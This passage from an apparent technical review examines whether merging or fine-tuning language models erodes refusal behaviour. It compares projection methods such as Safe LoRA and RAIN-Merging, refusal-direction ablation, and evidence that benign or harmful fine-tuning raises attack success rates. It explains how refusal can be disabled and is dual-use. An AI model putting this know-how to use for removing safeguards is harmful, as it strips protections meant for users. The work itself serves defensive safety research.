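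For comparison, Wang and colleagues applied *RAIN-Merging* to the same coding agent. The agent's behavior stayed almost the same, at 170 steps and 263 tokens per step, but its solve rate also barely changed, at 43.2 percent. A merge can preserve a behavior by adding very little to the model, so a test of protection also has to show that the model gained the new skill.

The solve rate was 51.0 percent with 200 steps of calibration data, almost the same as with 100. Each step contains up to four markers with six recorded tokens each, so 200 steps could supply 4,800 input vectors, enough to leave no null space in most of the model's weight matrices, which have 4,096 inputs. But the inputs near the markers probably lie mostly in far fewer directions, and the implementation enforces the condition on only a sample of those inputs.

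### What the methods would protect in a safety-trained model

The table compares the four methods that delete part of a task vector by projection.

| Method | What it protects | Data it needs | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JNSP (Xia) | Every other task in the merge | None | The part of each task vector along the other tasks' leading input directions |
| NUFILT (Qiu and colleagues) | Tasks merged earlier | None | The part along the leading input directions of the accumulated update, some of which an adapter restores |
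| *RAIN-Merging* | The markers around a model's reasoning | 150 reasoning examples, plus 365 for the coefficients | The part that acts on inputs at the markers |
| M2A (Wang and colleagues) | Switches between thinking and tool use | 100 steps from an agent's runs | The part that acts on inputs near the switches, and the whole change in skipped layers |

Another way to avoid the deletion is to constrain the donor before fine-tuning. *RAIN-Merging* describes one such method, OSRM (Zhang and Zhou, 2025), which constrains the subspaces of LoRA adapters to reduce interference when they are later merged. The donor can then learn its skill within the permitted directions instead of losing part of it afterwards. Like OrthoReg, OSRM can't help with a donor that has already been fine-tuned.

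None of these results shows that projection preserves refusal or honesty. Xia tested only image classification and language understanding. The main experiments in *RAIN-Merging* cover instruction following, reasoning, general ability and agent tasks. Its ethics statement warns that merging can cause safety drift, including new jailbreak risks. Wang and colleagues tested agent tasks, mathematics and instruction following. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy and forgetting on image and language tasks.

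Activation-based projection could in principle protect an aligned base, because it needs only the model and examples of the behavior. It would record the layer inputs while the model refuses harmful requests, then project a capability vector onto the null space of those inputs. But refusal is harder to protect than markers are. The same few markers appear in every conversation, so a hundred or so examples can cover most of the inputs around them. Harmful requests vary in topic, language and disguise, and an adaptive attacker looks for wordings that the recorded examples missed. Recording more requests would cover more of these wordings but would also remove more of the skill.

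## Whether safety occupies its own subspace

Projection can protect refusal only if someone knows which directions to protect. The third step of the argument for safe merging assumes that such directions exist and that skills do not affect them. Two findings from 2024 made this look plausible. Later work also found that the directions identified in 2024 matter for refusal, but it raised doubts about whether protecting them would be enough.

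### The case for a compact safety region

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that about 3 percent of the weights in Llama-2 chat models were needed for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. A similar search within each weight matrix identified about 2.5 percent of its directions. Without these parts, the smaller model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0 to over 90 percent, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally.

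The 3 percent figure leaves out weights that support both refusal and general ability. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including the shared ones, general accuracy fell to about 35 percent. Much of what a model uses to refuse therefore also supports its general ability.

The other finding concerns activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single activation direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. The effect on other abilities was small.

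This control depended on the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation). With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 79.9 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6 percent with its default one.

### Necessary and exhaustive directions

Each paper identifies a part of the model without which refusal largely stops. Protecting an aligned base would also require the protected set to contain every weight change that can disable refusal, or at least every such change that a capability vector is likely to make.

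Suppose a refusal signal passes through two layers with one weight each, so that its strength is w₂w₁, and both weights equal 1. Setting w₁ to 0 stops refusal, so w₁ is necessary. But setting w₂ to 0 also stops refusal, even if w₁ is frozen, and this change is orthogonal to the first.

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights that mattered most for safety would protect Llama-2-7B-chat during fine-tuning on harmless instructions. With nothing frozen, ten training examples raised the static attack success rate to 53 percent, and fifty raised it to 91 percent. With 67 percent of the model's weights frozen, the figures were 23 and 85 percent. Freezing helped with ten examples but gave little protection with fifty, even though the frozen part was more than twenty times as large as the supposed safety region. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around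 the original safety mechanism.

### Looking for a safety subspace in five models

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the directions of the weight changes from safety training are specific to safety. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

The researchers built candidate subspaces from two kinds of weight change. The alignment update is the released chat model minus its pretrained base. Because it includes everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, such as following instructions, they also made a narrower safety update by fine-tuning base models on safe answers only. For each weight matrix, they computed the SVD of the update and kept the leading 1 to 99 percent of its directions. By the paper's formulas, these are output directions, whereas the projections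 in JNSP and *RAIN-Merging* remove input directions.

Two controls show whether the leading directions are special. One uses randomly chosen singular directions of the same update, and the other uses directions from a random matrix.

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each chat model on math problems and another on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each new update that lay in the candidate subspace and added it back to the chat model. They measured usefulness as accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. For Qwen2.5-1.5B and the alignment update, the results were:

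| Part of the new update that was kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 47% | 1.55 |
| Leading 25% of alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 |
| Random 25% of alignment directions | 50% | 1.66 |
| 25% of directions from a random matrix | 50% | 1.65 |
| Leading 50% of alignment directions | 55% | 1.92 |
| Random 50% of alignment directions | 53% | 1.78 |
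| 50% of directions from a random matrix | 53% | 1.74 |
| Everything | 61% | 2.09 |

The leading quarter of the directions accounted for 43 percent of the full gain in math and 46 percent of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with about 20 percent of each for a random quarter. Any change along the leading alignment directions therefore has a large effect, whether the training data are useful or harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions reflect general learning rather than safety.

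The energy fractions support the same conclusion. The share of an update's energy inside the candidate subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it would for a random subspace, and was about the same for math and harmful updates. A test based on energy alone would not have distinguished the harmful update from the useful one or detected the leading directions' larger effect on behavior.

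The larger models fit this account less well. In Llama-2-7B, the leading quarter accounted for 36 percent of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for a random quarter. For math, the shares were 40 and 30 percent. In the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the leading quarter's advantage over a random quarter was also bigger for harmfulness than for math at this setting. Alignment directions may therefore be somewhat more relevant to safety than to math in these models. But the math comparisons rest on differences of a single percentage point, so the evidence is inconclusive.

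### Removing the directions, and comparing updates

The second experiment is closer to what a projection method does. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80 percent math problems and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. If harmfulness had its own directions, removing them should have reduced it while leaving the math skill mostly intact. Removing the leading directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it lowered harmfulness at a similar rate.

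The size of this effect is hard to judge from the published tables because their captions describe keeping the directions, while the text describes removing them. The scores rise as the fraction of directions grows, which fits the captions better. On either reading, math accuracy and harmfulness rise and fall together.

A safety subspace could still exist outside the leading alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing whole updates. They measured subspace overlap on the output side, keeping enough directions to hold a chosen share of each update's energy. The harmful update undoes what alignment did, so if safety had its own subspace, one would expect the harmful and alignment updates to share the most directions. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the harmful and math updates overlapped the most. The harmful and alignment updates were not the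 most overlapping pair in any layer of any model.

Part of this could come from the training setup. The math and harmful updates both start from the chat model and use the same short training recipe, while the alignment update comes from the developer's much longer training. The narrower safety update partly avoids this problem because the researchers trained it themselves. With that update, the largest overlap was between safety and math, and safety overlapped much less with harmfulness.

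However, the safety training behind the narrower update lowered the harmfulness score of the Llama-2-7B base only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released chat model scores 1.74. A subspace built from a model with such weak safety training may contain little of what makes a well-aligned model refuse.

The main result also held for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization, a common method for teaching a model to prefer one answer over another. Projecting single layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not separate safety from math either. Under projection, two Qwen models kept stable scores on a general knowledge test and refused less than about 6 percent of harmless prompts, so neither general damage nor excessive refusal explains the harmfulness scores.

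These experiments are strong evidence against the popular method of treating the leading directions of an alignment update as the safety subspace. They do not rule out every subspace, because the candidates all came from weight updates. None were computed from a layer's inputs on harmful prompts, which activation-based projection would use.

### One activation direction, many weight changes

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that those from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from math prompts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the single refusal direction, because the two studies measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions along which activations vary most, which may mostly reflect topic and wording. A direction can control refusal without being among them. They accept that such directions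 exist in a given model, but dispute that these form a stable subspace that holds all of safety and nothing else.

Weight space also has many more directions than activation space. Two weight changes that write to the same output direction u are orthogonal whenever they respond to perpendicular input directions. A layer with 4,096 inputs therefore allows 4,096 mutually orthogonal weight changes that move the activations along the same u. Each could weaken refusal on different prompts. Changes in earlier layers can also weaken refusal without writing to u, for instance by making the model worse at detecting harmful requests.

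Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) found in *You Snooze, You Lose* that the weight changes that make LoRA adapters safe can be nearly orthogonal across professional fields. For each of eight fields, such as medicine and law, they trained one adapter on field data alone and another on the same data plus safety examples. Subtracting the first from the second gives the safety change for that field. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine between these changes across fields was only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its own safe version.

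The effect on activations was much more uniform. Arazzi and colleagues trained a separate network to turn unsafe adapters into safe ones. When they applied it to an adapter not used in its training, the model's activations moved 36.7 units along a single predetermined refusal direction on harmful prompts, but only 6.1 on harmless questions from the adapter's field. Very different weight changes can apparently produce refusal through much the same activation direction.

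The low cosine may overstate how much the safety changes depend on the field. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* found that even adapters for the same task can have nearly unrelated weights if their training starts from different random seeds. A fairer baseline would be the cosine between two safety changes for the same field from separate training runs. Arazzi and colleagues also started from pretrained models that had no refusal behavior to lose, so their result describes how an adapter acquires safety, not how a merge damages an aligned base model.

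A near-zero cosine between a capability vector and any one safety vector is weak evidence that merging will preserve refusal. Safety vectors can be nearly orthogonal to each other, so a capability vector could be orthogonal to the one a developer has and still disturb refusal by overlapping with another.

A safety subspace can also look compact because of the method used to construct it. Ma and colleagues derive theirs from a copy of the model edited to remove refusals, and it is almost one-dimensional. In each of the five bases they compared, the largest singular value was 69 to 96 times the next one. Arditi and colleagues show that a change of this form is enough to remove most refusals. The concentration may therefore reflect the edit rather than how safety training originally spread refusal through the weights. The concentration also did not predict how well the bases withstood adaptive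 attacks.

### Several kinds of refusal

Even in activations, a single direction does not fully describe refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 categories of prompts, including harmful prompts, incomplete prompts, and requests for something the model cannot do. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal.

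Strengthening any of the directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for more information. Suppressing the safety direction was more selective. It largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in the non-safety categories.

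Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, likewise found that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough to control refusals in general. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, treats refusal in Qwen models as a subspace of several dimensions and notes that more work is needed on how the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other.

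These results are compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding, which shows that the model has at least one direction that controls refusal, not that it has only one. *Minionese* (2026) also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Protecting the refusal direction would therefore not necessarily protect harm recognition. None of these studies looked for a direction for honesty.

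### Whether better methods can find the region

One reply to the negative results is that a safety region exists but current methods locate it badly. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four published methods, including Wei and colleagues' method. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts, then divided the number of weights (or larger units) that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio would be 1 if the region were a fixed property of the model.

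The ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72 for three of the methods, with one case as low as 0.01. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published regions for the fourth method, which looks for whole safety layers. Removing the components that also matter for ordinary requests lowered the ratio further. In Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, it lowered one scoring method's ratio for the top 1 percent of weights from 0.29 to 0.18.

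Li and colleagues take these values as evidence against a stable region. But ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost none in common, so a ratio of 0.18 suggests that some weights do matter for safety across datasets. The rest of the region changes with the prompts, even though nine of the ten sets came from the same collection. When each set covered only one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, regions for similar types tended to overlap more under the scoring methods from Wei and colleagues. A region estimated from one set of harmful requests may therefore miss weights the model needs to refuse others.

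In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) accept that safety and skills are entangled at the level of individual weights, but argue that a different set of axes can separate them better. To find these axes, they record each layer's inputs while the model processes harmful prompts paired with refusals, and compute the main directions of those inputs. They then express the weights in terms of these axes, freeze the 10 percent that affect the safety loss most, and fine-tune the rest.

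Fine-tuning a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B with nothing frozen gave an average score of 53.8 over four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. Freezing 10 percent of the ordinary weights gave 34.0, and freezing 50 percent gave 18.4. Freezing only 10 percent in the new coordinates gave 14.7.

This is the best evidence here that the choice of directions matters, and it favors directions computed from inputs, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test. But it falls far short of showing that a compact subspace holds all of safety. Ten percent of the coordinates in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs is about 1.7 million numbers, and some attacks still succeeded. Like OSRM, the method works during fine-tuning, so it can't help with a donor model that has already been fine-tuned.

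## Why fine-tuning can drift into safety-sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that starting a fine-tuning run orthogonal to the directions on which refusal depends does not ensure that refusal is preserved. The gradient changes as the weights change, so training can turn toward those directions later. Their formula for the damage caused by a weight change applies to any merge, but their account of where training goes applies only to some merges.

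### Safety loss as a weighted length

Springer and colleagues measure safety as the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers on safety prompts. The safety loss is the drop in that average. For a small change Δ to the weights of an aligned model,

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ssᵀ over the safety prompts and the aligned model's answers to them, where s is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights. ΔᵀFΔ is therefore the average of (s · Δ)². To a first approximation, s · Δ is the change that Δ makes in an answer's log-probability, so the loss is half the mean squared change in the log-probabilities of the model's own answers. Störk's formula for a linear layer has the same form, with inputs in place of gradients.

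The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the safety loss along its eigenvector. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and Δ moves the weights by 0.1 along the first and by 10 along the second. The cosine between Δ and the high-curvature direction is only 0.01, yet each movement adds 0.5 to the loss. The damage depends on the length of Δ weighted by curvature, which the plain angle doesn't measure.

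*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a method of selecting fine-tuning data. It also shows that the probability of any given set of bad answers, averaged over the chosen prompts, can rise by at most √(loss/2). A loss of 0.02 therefore allows a rise of up to 10 percentage points. The bound applies only to the average, so it gives little protection against adaptive attacks.

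### A random update barely touches the subspace

Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F. In a model with n weights, a random update has on average d/n of its squared length in that subspace. With 1,000 sensitive directions and eight billion weights, that fraction is one in eight million. The expected safety loss from a random update of length η is η²/2 times the average curvature over all n directions. This loss is tiny if only a few directions are sharply curved.

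Springer and colleagues present this as a null model and reject it, because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal within a few steps. But the null model's failure does not show that curvature is the cause. Xia measured far more overlap between task vectors than between random vectors, so real updates may have a component along the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues treat that as a separate, simpler case, in which the safety loss grows with the square of training time.

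### How training can turn toward safety

Their main result concerns training that starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive subspace. It requires three properties at the aligned starting model, which together make up the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions hold nearly all the curvature of the safety loss, and each of them is sharply curved.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component along those directions.
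3. **Curvature coupling.** As the model moves along the gradient, the gradient itself turns toward those directions. The number γ measures how strongly, weighted by the curvature of the safety loss.

Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg

plus smaller terms. The first term nearly avoids the sensitive subspace, but the second need not.

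A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this drift can happen. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a + ab, and let the safety loss be b²/2, which has a curvature of 1. Both weights start at 0, where the fine-tuning gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first increases a and leaves b alone. Once a is positive, lowering b reduces the fine-tuning loss through the term ab, so b starts to fall. After a short time t, the weights are approximately (t, −t²/2). At t = 0.2, b has moved by 0.02 and the safety loss is 0.0002. At t = 0.4, b has moved by 0.08 and the safety loss is 0.0032, 16 times as much.

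In the general result, the curvature-weighted drift into the subspace is at least about γt²/2. The safety loss is half the square of this drift, or about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the early drift by 4 and the early loss by 16.

At t = 0.2, the task vector in the example has a cosine of about −0.1 with the safety direction, so only 1 percent of its squared length lies along that direction. It would still count as near-orthogonal. Whether that component is harmless depends on the curvature.

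### What the fourth-power law assumes

Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but only for models that meet their condition. The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The aligned model already gives ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities, so small changes have no first-order effect on safety. An appendix replaces this with a weaker requirement on the loss near the starting point.
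- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. In practice, trainers use random batches of data and optimizers such as AdamW.
- The losses are smooth and the training time is short. The theorem guarantees that some such period exists, but not how long it lasts.
- The initial overlap ε is small compared with γ. Up to a constant factor, the curved part of the path overtakes the straight part only after t = 2ε/γ. Before that, ordinary overlap can dominate.
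- The sensitive subspace stays roughly where it was. The appendix lets it rotate, but the rotation lowers the guaranteed drift, and the coupling has to outweigh it. This is odd, because the main text presents rotation as a reason why safety collapses.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the bound may guarantee nothing in the period it describes. The gap can be closed in the ideal case, where moving along g has no first-order effect on the safety answers. The loss can't be negative whether one follows the path forward or backward in time, so its t³ term must be zero. But the t⁴ term then includes second-order effects of moving along g, which could add to the effect of the drift or cancel it. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible under strong assumptions, but the proof doesn't guarantee it as a minimum.

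### What the experiments tested

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* support the Fisher formula more than the law. To check for low-rank sensitivity, Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions per weight matrix, and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply. But 100 gradients can give at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this drop is due to the small sample.

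*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares safety prompts with science questions. In its baseline model, the top eigenvalues accounted for 49 percent of the measured curvature for safety prompts and 27 percent for science questions. The curvature is more concentrated for safety prompts, but the science questions also depend on relatively few directions.

Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5:

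| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions selected to break safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
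| High-risk financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Poor medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama LoRA runs scored slightly lower on harmfulness than the original model. Fine-tuning on the same 100 math problems left Llama almost unchanged but made Qwen far more harmful.

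For each run, the researchers also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the compressed weight change. When they trained all weights, the score was higher for the bad medical and financial advice than for the harmless datasets. But it was not clearly higher for the instructions selected to break safety, even though these did great damage. The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA, which is a serious limitation for merging because many donors are LoRA adapters. And since bad medical advice is harmful in content, its high score is only weak evidence that the measure can detect danger in data with harmless content.

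None of these experiments varied the training time, and the researchers did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available time course. In 22 LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled had risen by a median of 9 percentage points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. The median increase doubled between steps 25 and 50, but each later doubling of training time added only 2 points. The law is therefore of little use for forecasting how many more harmful requests a model will fulfil. These results don't refute it, though, because compliance is not the same quantity as the safety loss and any fourth-power period may have ended before step 25.

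There is better evidence that the sensitive directions move during training. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly estimated the gradient of a safety score while fine-tuning four models on four tasks. Its leading part kept an average cosine of at least 0.8 with the earlier estimate for 16 steps, and the similarity gradually fell during training. Re-estimating these directions every 24 steps, instead of every 16 as their method normally does, raised the ASR by 3.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the task. Outdated directions may not be the only cause, because each new estimate comes with an update that directly improves safety, and re-estimating less often also reduces the number of these updates.

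Fixed protection, which chooses what to protect before training, still helped somewhat. On Llama-3.1-8B, four such methods all gave a lower attack success rate than plain fine-tuning on every task. For math, their rates were 24.5 to 28.0 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for plain fine-tuning and 24.0 percent before fine-tuning.

### From recognizing harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning damages the late layers that turn a model's recognition of harm into a refusal, while the recognition itself stays intact. Measuring drift in the weights alone does not identify which part of the model's behavior breaks. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training with 256 examples, which brought its attack success rate (ASR) to zero. Training all its weights on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the ASR to 85.7 percent. With LoRA, the ASR rose to 24.5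 percent after 100 instructions and 58.8 percent after 5,000, so LoRA delayed the damage more than it prevented it.

Choosing instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety did not prevent the collapse either, although in one comparison it lowered the ASR from 83.0 to 54.2 percent. This fits the claim that avoiding an initial conflict is not enough, but the selected instructions were not exactly orthogonal to safety.

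Guo and colleagues measured the largest safety curvature in each layer to locate the damage. Extra refusal training had reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, it rose 11.2-fold in an output matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Part of this rise may be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause, because the researchers computed the curvature from gradients on fixed refusal answers, and those gradients grow when the model becomes less sure of refusing. But the middle layers became flatter, so this can't be the whole explanation.

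They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9 percent of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the model computes its first word directly from that output. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the layers after them still pushed the model toward complying.

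After the model was fine-tuned on 100 instructions, training it on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero. Without retraining, starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase lowered the ASR from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. Both results suggest that the model could still recognize harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The probes worked as well as before in every version at the last word of the request. Just before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87 percent in the others. Probes can't show whether a model uses the information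 they detect, but these results do rule out a general loss of the distinction in these tests.

The damage seems to extend beyond the last layer, though. Cao and colleagues found that the versions with weakened refusal began to diverge from the others between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the layers. *DataShield* (2026) also found that a measure of compliance rose from the middle layers onward. A merge that left only the last layer untouched would therefore probably not preserve refusal.

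### From a training run to a merge

Merging adds the net weight change from fine-tuning in one step. This capability vector already includes any drift that occurred during training, and merging causes no further drift. If the donor was fine-tuned from the aligned base, adding only that vector to the base at a merge coefficient of 1 reproduces the donor, including all its safety loss.

For a smaller coefficient λ, the Fisher formula gives

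safety loss ≈ λ² × ½ τᵀFτ

A coefficient of 0.5 would leave a quarter of the loss, and 0.2 would leave 4 percent. These figures are inferences from the formula, since Springer and colleagues did not test merges, and they apply only while the loss is roughly quadratic. Under Jung and colleagues' bound, a quarter of the loss still allows half the original rise in the probability of bad answers, so the ASR need not fall by three quarters.

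The safety loss grows with the fourth power of training time, but not of the merge coefficient. In the two-weight example, training to t = 0.4 and then halving the task vector gives (0.2, −0.04), with a safety loss of 0.0008. Stopping at t = 0.2 gives (0.2, −0.02), with a loss of 0.0002. Both move the skill weight *a* equally far, but the scaled-down vector causes four times the safety loss. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) derives the same difference for ordinary gradient training. Scaling a finished task vector by λ scales its curved part by λ, while scaling the learning rate by λ scales that part by λ². If the law holds, a briefly trained donor should be safer than a longer-trained one merged at a reduced coefficient, for about the same gain in skill.

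The part of the task vector that comes from curvature may be small. Crisostomi shows that after one epoch of gradient descent, the task vector is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate, and that curvature enters only in later epochs. In experiments on image models, the first epoch's gradient dominated the path in both length and direction. But even a small component can be harmful if it lies along a sharply curved direction.

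Many donors were fine-tuned from the pretrained model or another chat model rather than from the aligned base. For these donors, the three properties describe a different point in weight space, so the theory gives no reason to expect drift toward the aligned base's sensitive directions. The Fisher formula, with F computed at the aligned base, still applies if the capability vector is short enough. If the vector is long, the formula may underestimate the damage because the curvature can increase along it, as it did in the last layer in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

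With two capability vectors, the safety loss also contains the cross term λ₁λ₂τ₁ᵀFτ₂, which may not be zero even when the vectors are orthogonal. Suppose two donor models learned unrelated skills but drifted equally far along the same sensitive direction. Adding both vectors in full doubles the drift and causes four times the safety loss of adding either alone, even if the cosine similarity between them is close to zero.

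Springer and colleagues also argue that projection protects only temporarily unless it tracks the sensitive subspace as it moves. This objection is weaker for a finished task vector, because removing its component in the aligned base's sensitive subspace removes all the drift there, whenever in training it occurred. The protection can still fail if the subspace estimate is wrong, or if the rest of the vector is so large that the quadratic formula no longer holds.

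## Projecting capability vectors away from a safety subspace

Removing the harmful part of a finished task vector requires estimating which directions matter for safety. The easiest way is to subtract one published model from another, which requires no harmful prompts or training. Several methods do this, but some treat a large overlap with the resulting directions as a good sign and others treat it as a bad one.

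### Keeping the part along alignment

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a LoRA adapter after someone has trained it on an aligned chat model. For each weight matrix, they subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights to get an alignment matrix V. They then multiply the adapter's update Δ by

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

which keeps only the part of its output that lies in the span of V's columns. They do this only in matrices where the cosine between Δ and its projected version is below a threshold. The hypothesis is that updates harm safety when they point away from alignment, so Safe LoRA deletes what is orthogonal to V and keeps what overlaps with it.

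In Llama-2-7B, the matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapt are square (4,096 by 4,096). If V is invertible, as the difference between two trained matrices normally is, its columns span the whole output space, so Ĉ removes nothing. The exact formula still reduced harmfulness in a test, perhaps because V was nearly singular and the computed inverse was inexact.

The main results use a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is not a projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each left singular vector of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the corresponding singular value. These factors sum to ‖V‖, so they average ‖V‖/4,096 over 4,096 output directions. Unless ‖V‖ is far larger than fine-tuning normally makes it, C shrinks most of the update to nearly zero.

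One of the main results looks like such a deletion. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 3.0 to 95.8 percent, and applying C to every adapted matrix brought the ASR back to 3.0 percent. The model's score for general conversation also returned to about its original level, 6.34 compared with 6.31 before training. Removing the adapter would also have restored both scores.

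The results are more informative when Safe LoRA changes only a few matrices. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples, and the threshold selected 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. The ASR fell from 45.5 to 8.8 percent, while the summarization score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8 (it was 34 before fine-tuning). Most of the damage to safety apparently depended on a few matrices that mattered little for summarization. Safe LoRA also lowered the ASR from 86.7 to 6.7 percent after training on the harmless Alpaca instructions. On a Gemma model trained on the summarization mixture, though, the ASR fell only from 93.3 to 32.4 percent, and the summarization score fell by 3.5 points.

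A later test by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, gave even less consistent results. They trained two models on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. With its default threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA lowered the ASR of Gemma-3-4B from 48.9 to 4.0 percent, but on Llama-3.2-3B the ASR was 62.1 percent with Safe LoRA and 60.6 percent without it. At a lower threshold of 0.35, which Hsu and colleagues had used for summarization, Safe LoRA selected very few matrices and made almost no difference. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

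CSULoRA replaces the threshold with gradual shrinking. It keeps the part of an update that lies in the leading alignment directions on both the input and output sides, and shrinks each of the other parts more if it holds more energy. With this method, both models had an attack success rate below 2 percent. Llama kept about 60 percent of its gain in instruction following, and Gemma kept all of it. But the shrinking can be severe, since an update with all its energy in one of the other parts would shrink to a twenty-first of its length. The benefit may therefore come partly from adding less of the adapter, and the baselines do not test this because none of them simply scales the adapter down.

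An update that overlaps with the alignment subspace can also, in principle, be unsafe. Adding −V to the chat model turns it back into the pretrained model and undoes all of the chat model's safety training. Because −V lies entirely in the span of V, exact projection onto that span leaves it unchanged. Any subspace that contains an update also contains its negative, and both have the same energy fraction.

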